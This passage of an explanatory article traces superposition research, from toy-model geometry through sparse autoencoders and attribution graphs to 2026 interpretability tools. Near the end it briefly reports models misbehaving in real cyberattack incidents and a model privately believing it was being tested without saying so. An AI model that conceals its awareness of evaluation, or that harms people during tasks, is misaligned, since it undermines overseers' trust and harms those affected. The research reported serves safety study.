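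If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below about 0.18. If it is half as important, the limit is 0.67.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off by training models. They varied p from 1 to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, with ten models for each combination. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is absent, shares the dimension with the first, or occupies it alone. As in the calculation, the features share the dimension only when they are sparse enough, and the more they differ in importance, the sparser they must be. The boundaries are fairly sharp because the best solution switches abruptly when the loss of one arrangement drops below that of another.

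The calculation compares only two candidates, though, so it wrongly implies that superposition is optimal at every p below 1 when the features are equally important. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free case exactly and found another solution, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and each output is roughly the average of the two inputs. He called this the "confused feature" regime, which occurs when sparsity is low and both features matter. With equal importances and weights of exactly 1/√2, this solution has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than that of W = [1, −1] once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

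The threshold also depends on the values that features take. Shi and colleagues show that in the same example with features that are either on or off, superposition beats dropping one of two equal features only when p is below 1/2. They also show that no linear readout can recover more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse the features are, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as p falls. Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear readout, called a probe, but a poor score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

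### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

With 20 features of steadily falling importance and 5 dimensions, the linear model learned the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU model did the same on dense data. As the data became sparser, less important features began to share dimensions in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

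To study the arrangements more closely, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They defined the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension it gets, as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The numerator is how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features, including itself, share its direction. In an opposite pair, D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions, each with its own geometric shape:

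| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The models often split their dimensions into small blocks at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its block. Many of the shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another. In McGrath's solution, the loss has two separate minima for some settings, which suggests that the jumps may occur when a model moves from one minimum to the other.

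The shapes depend on details of the setup. Researchers at Redwood Research later analyzed a variant with a quadratic objective, using a quantity they called capacity, which Shi and colleagues show is identical to dimensionality. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Redwood's objective tends to produce one large block of shared dimensions, whereas the ReLU model forms small polytopes. In the Redwood model, sharing dimensions helps only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare large values.

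Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together are usually at right angles, or side by side if there isn't room. If there is even less room, the model merges them and represents only their sum. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

Overlap can even help when features are correlated, because one active feature is evidence for the others. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a ReLU model with few dimensions arranges the twelve months in a circle, with each month's vector close to its neighbors'. With six or more dimensions, the model arranges them in opposite pairs instead. The circle also appears in a 1,000-dimensional model trained on word counts from real text with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Independent features, which most of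 the 2022 experiments used, are therefore a poor guide to the geometry of features in language.

### Computing with shared neurons

To test whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input, with inputs now ranging from −1 to 1. The hidden layer had its own ReLU, which gave it a privileged basis. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, and a network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution.

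The larger version had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by the obvious method. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and handled the less important features. At 0.1%, all neurons were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. These resemble neurons in real language models that look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other things.

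These networks can share a neuron unequally between two features. Suppose a neuron receives 2x₁ − ½x₂ and passes half its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the activation is 2, so the first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets 4 instead of 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the activation is ½, so the second output correctly gets 1, and the first gets ¼ instead of 0. Whenever the first feature would cause the large error, another neuron pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

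Absolute value is an easy case, because each output depends on only one input. Computing many functions seems to require a much wider network than storing their results. Storing the results of d yes-or-no functions can take as few as about log d dimensions. But Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of these functions, a network of fixed depth and width m can compute at most about m²/log m functions.

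### What the authors expected to generalize

Superposition also made the toy models easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause errors. With superposition, the output for a feature, which would otherwise depend on that feature alone, also depends slightly on many others, and an attacker can change all of them at once. When Elhage and colleagues allowed changes up to a tenth of the average input's size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to the problem in real networks, since there are other good explanations.

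Anthropic's team expected superposition, and the mix of polysemantic and single-feature neurons, to carry over to real networks, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples as well. They were much less sure about the learning dynamics and the geometry, which seemed to them "too elegant to be true". As evidence for superposition in real networks, they noted that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are rarer, and are very common in the first MLP layer of language models. These facts fit the theory, but the team already knew them, and other explanations are possible.

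Researchers at several organizations reproduced the toy results with their own code, working from an early draft. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities and the sudden jumps in training. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams, as did Kshitij Sachan and colleagues at Redwood. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions, which matters for applying the theory to language models because many of them don't use a plain ReLU.

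### From the toy model to language models

The most direct attempt to apply the toy model to real language models concerns scaling laws, the regular way in which loss falls as models grow. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used nearly the same model with features of unequal frequency, and controlled the amount of superposition through a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With little superposition, the loss came from the rare features that the model left out, so how it fell with width depended on how feature frequencies were distributed. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because the loss follows the squared overlaps between feature vectors, and when many vectors share m dimensions, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/m.

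Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m. Apart from a portion that remains at any model size, the loss fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04.

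The overlaps are weak evidence, because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and tens of thousands of tokens must overlap in a few thousand dimensions. The exponent is more informative, but larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they did not test this. Tokens are also a crude stand-in for the abstract features the hypothesis is about. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider the mechanism behind it unproven.

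The theory of the toy model has also advanced. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As width increased, the represented group grew continuously until it included every feature. The width at which this happens is, up to a constant factor,

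m* ≈ E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For n = 10,000 and E = 50 the expression gives about 265. Below m*, the loss comes mainly from missing features and depends little on width. The 1/m decline begins only above it.

The same expression appears in compressed sensing as the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse signal, and Elhage and colleagues had already used it to bound how much superposition their model could achieve. It implies that if each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, the number of features a model can recover grows only in proportion to its dimensions, because adding features also increases the number that are active. The exponential number of almost orthogonal directions therefore doesn't mean that a model can recover exponentially many such features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that, under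 suitable conditions, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) can identify exactly which features are active.

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses a similar critical width to predict how well a small model can imitate a larger one. In tests on 48 configurations of the toy model, the predicted minimum losses followed the trend in the actual ones closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but were off in size by an average of 94%.

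Applying any of these formulas to a language model requires knowing how many features the model has and how many are active at once. Nobody knows either number, but Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers could eventually estimate both from measured losses.

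## How the three papers shaped Anthropic's later research

"Toy Models of Superposition" also explained why the team cared about the problem. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a complete list of the model's features would be a promising tool, because researchers could then make statements about all the features at once, which would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. A useful claim would be that none of the model's deception features take part in certain circuits. The goal isn't to show that it has no such features, because a model that represents the world probably needs one.

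Because of superposition, researchers can't list a model's features by listing its neurons, as they could if every feature had its own neuron. They also can't find features in the residual stream by removing one feature's direction from the activations and looking for the next feature in what remains, because this also removes parts of any features that overlap with the first. Elhage and colleagues considered studying a model on one narrow kind of text at a time, since features that occur together are often at right angles. They thought this was unlikely to be enough, because a claim about safety has to hold for all text, including text unlike the training data.

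"Toy Models of Superposition" described three ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train models without it, or researchers could take an ordinary model and work out its feature directions afterwards. They could also combine the two approaches by training a model with somewhat less superposition, so that its features are easier to recover.

### Changing how models are trained

In the toy models, penalizing the total size of the hidden activations removes superposition but increases the loss. The increase could be large for language models because so many features are rare. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A neuron for each such person would rarely be active. However, the constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts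 model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so it can have more neurons for the same amount of computation and should have less superposition.

The team had already tried changing the architecture in June 2022, three months before the toy-model paper. It replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

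Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and the function multiplies each input by its softmax share. With four neurons, inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give outputs of about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, while four inputs of 2 give outputs of only 0.5 each. The function therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature that uses one.

Some of the authors then judged 600 neurons from models with 1 to 64 layers, without knowing which neurons came from SoLU models. They could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons from ordinary models and 60% of those from SoLU models. SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, as expected if superposition is useful. An extra layer normalization after the activation function removed this penalty, but the team came to believe it did so partly by allowing superposition again. When no single neuron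 dominates, the normalization scales the small activations back up, so features spread across many neurons can still have an effect. SoLU seemed to make some features easier to read and others harder to find, and anyone who looked only at the neurons could miss the latter entirely.

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI restricted the weights instead of the activations, training small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights fixed at zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each task, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit closes a string with the correct quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces one signal that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses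 the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the QK circuit finds the opening mark and the OV circuit copies its type.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they aren't a way to build competitive systems. They may still be useful for research. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that even a poorly performing model without superposition would give researchers known features to check their methods against.

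### Recovering the features afterwards

Anthropic put most of its effort into the second approach, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a finished model. In its basic form, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The vector x holds the model's activations at one token, and f is a much longer list of feature values. The columns of W_d form the dictionary, and each is kept at length 1 and gives the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalizes error in the reconstruction x̂, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes total feature activity. The toy model compresses a known list of features into fewer dimensions, whereas the autoencoder starts from the compressed vector and has to infer the list.

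The penalty favors directions that match patterns the model often uses. Suppose an activation of length 1 lies halfway between two dictionary directions at right angles. Reconstructing it from both requires activity of about 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, but a direction that points straight at it would require only 1. If the pattern is common enough, including that direction lowers the loss. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to find out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it and at its effects on the output.

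"Towards Monosemanticity" (October 2023) applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to about 131,000 features. Most of the analysis used one with 4,096, which included features for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as text. On a 14-point scale for how well a person could explain a neuron or feature, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. Anthropic said the main obstacle to interpreting large models now looked like engineering rather than science.

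"Scaling Monosemanticity" (May 2024) extended the work to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and to the residual stream halfway through the model. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some features were abstract and responded to the same concept in different languages, and some related to deception or security flaws in code. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model claim to be the bridge.

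Even the largest dictionary was far from a complete list of the model's features. About 65% of the dictionary's features never became active. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. This matters for the 2022 plan, which depends on knowing that no features are missing.

### From features back to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them, so in March 2025 the team combined features with circuits in attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its output on a single prompt. The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its features read from the residual stream at one layer and predict the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The features can then replace the neurons. The team used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

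The researchers then run a prompt, fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model, and add an error term at each layer to correct the transcoder's errors. With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activation times a virtual weight. The 2021 paper had used the same idea in its thought experiment about freezing attention patterns. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

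The team said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information heads move but not why heads attend where they do. In a July 2025 note from Anthropic, Olah redescribed the attention heads from the 2021 paper in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature X into say(X), which makes the model output X, and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head matches X with prev(X) and writes the "say" versions of the features it finds there. The positive eigenvalues measured in 2021, when the team could not yet extract features, were an indirect sign of these mappings.

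An account of the whole model would have to read the virtual weights without reference to any prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that superposition prevents this even when the features are correct. The smallest toy model shows why. With W = [1, −1], the weights between its two features are

WᵀW = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

The model's task is to reproduce each feature, so the entries of 1 are useful. The entries of −1 are interference weights, which exist only because the two features share a dimension, though each looks like a circuit in which one feature suppresses the other. Interference weights affect the output and may be one cause of adversarial examples, but they don't help the model reproduce the features.

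Olah and colleagues trained two toy models that differed only in their random seed, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. "Towards Monosemanticity" had found a similar pattern in real models. Useful and interference weights can overlap in size, as with the base64 feature, so discarding small weights isn't enough. A more principled test is to remove each weight and see whether the loss rises, but with tens of millions of features there are hundreds of trillions of weights to test. Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem because they include only features that are active on the prompt. Olah and colleagues write that this was their main reason for developing the graphs.

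Some Anthropic researchers think it likely, but aren't convinced, that alignment work can mostly ignore interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied these weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They broke the model into virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, and scored each weight by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had already seen many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

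### Doubts about autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. The team cut back its work on autoencoders. By December 2025 it had made a broader change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

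Elhage and colleagues hoped to find problems that nobody suspected. The comparison with probes doesn't test this, because a probe needs labeled examples of a problem someone already suspects. It is also hard to tell whether autoencoders find unsuspected problems well. They can get similar scores on common quality measures whether the transformer is trained or has random weights, so a good score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

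Other researchers questioned whether a learned dictionary is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons gave circuits as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On a version of the Dallas question, the researchers found small groups of neurons for steps such as linking the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

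Cammarata, who worked with Olah on "Zoom In" and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. In "Zoom In", a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were.

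Cammarata also trained versions of the vision model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts into a neuron. The toy models behind the 2022 theory also merged correlated features when they had very little capacity, which weakens this result as evidence against the theory. For neurons that still seem to have several roles, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands from one case to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

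Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models, so they don't support the 2022 prediction that these models would have less superposition. The percentages are rough because they depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one function.

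A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. That test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

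Further support came from Anthropic's fellows program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. They tested such interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts.

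In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### Superposition in neurons and in the residual stream

These results challenge the claim that MLP neurons mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily, partly by changing what counts as one unit. In the toy models, the simplest case of superposition is two features that share a dimension in opposite directions. If a neuron had one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative, it would have two clean poles under Cammarata's method, but two features in one dimension under the 2022 definition. Shone and Dunlap's test of what a neuron writes "at once" would also miss this case,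 since a neuron can't be positive and negative at the same time.

The results don't remove superposition from the residual stream, and may even imply it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, all writing to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. This is 112 neurons per dimension, much like the ratio noted in the 2021 paper. Many neurons may write the same concept, but if even 1% of them write distinct ones, the model has more concepts than the stream has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Interpretable neurons would make a good dictionary, but because of this overlap, the virtual weights between them would still contain interference. Turner and colleagues make the same point about any set of features, however good.

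Goodfire doesn't expect neurons to be enough. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he predicted that the residual stream and attention would each need a different tool.

### What the team works on in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. A second reason is that models have misbehaved in incidents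 that include cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's new tools, which doesn't use a dictionary of features. Reinforcement learning trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn a residual stream activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation accurately from that description. As in a sparse autoencoder, the information has to pass through a restricted form, but here the form is ordinary text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings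 with other methods.

Another tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to interpret neurons' outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input number changes each output number. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives one matrix per layer, which translates that layer's activations into concepts the model might express. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find a small set of representations that the model can report, control and use in flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this set to the "global workspace" proposed by some theories of human cognition, but take no position on whether models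 have experiences.

The lens builds on the "logit lens" that the 2021 paper discussed, and both depend on the residual stream being a shared space in which directions have meaning. An improved version, which Anthropic described in October 2026, fits separate Jacobians to clusters of activations and learns how to combine them, but the result is still a single linear map at each layer. The assumption of linearity has lasted longer than the idea that each feature is a single direction. A note on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* argues that researchers could adapt most methods to features with several dimensions, but would have to start again if representations weren't linear.

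The team still studies features and their connections. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behavior. Neither natural language autoencoders nor the J-lens produces the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted in 2022. These tools can show that a model is representing something dangerous on a particular input, but if they find nothing, the model may still have a harmful mechanism.
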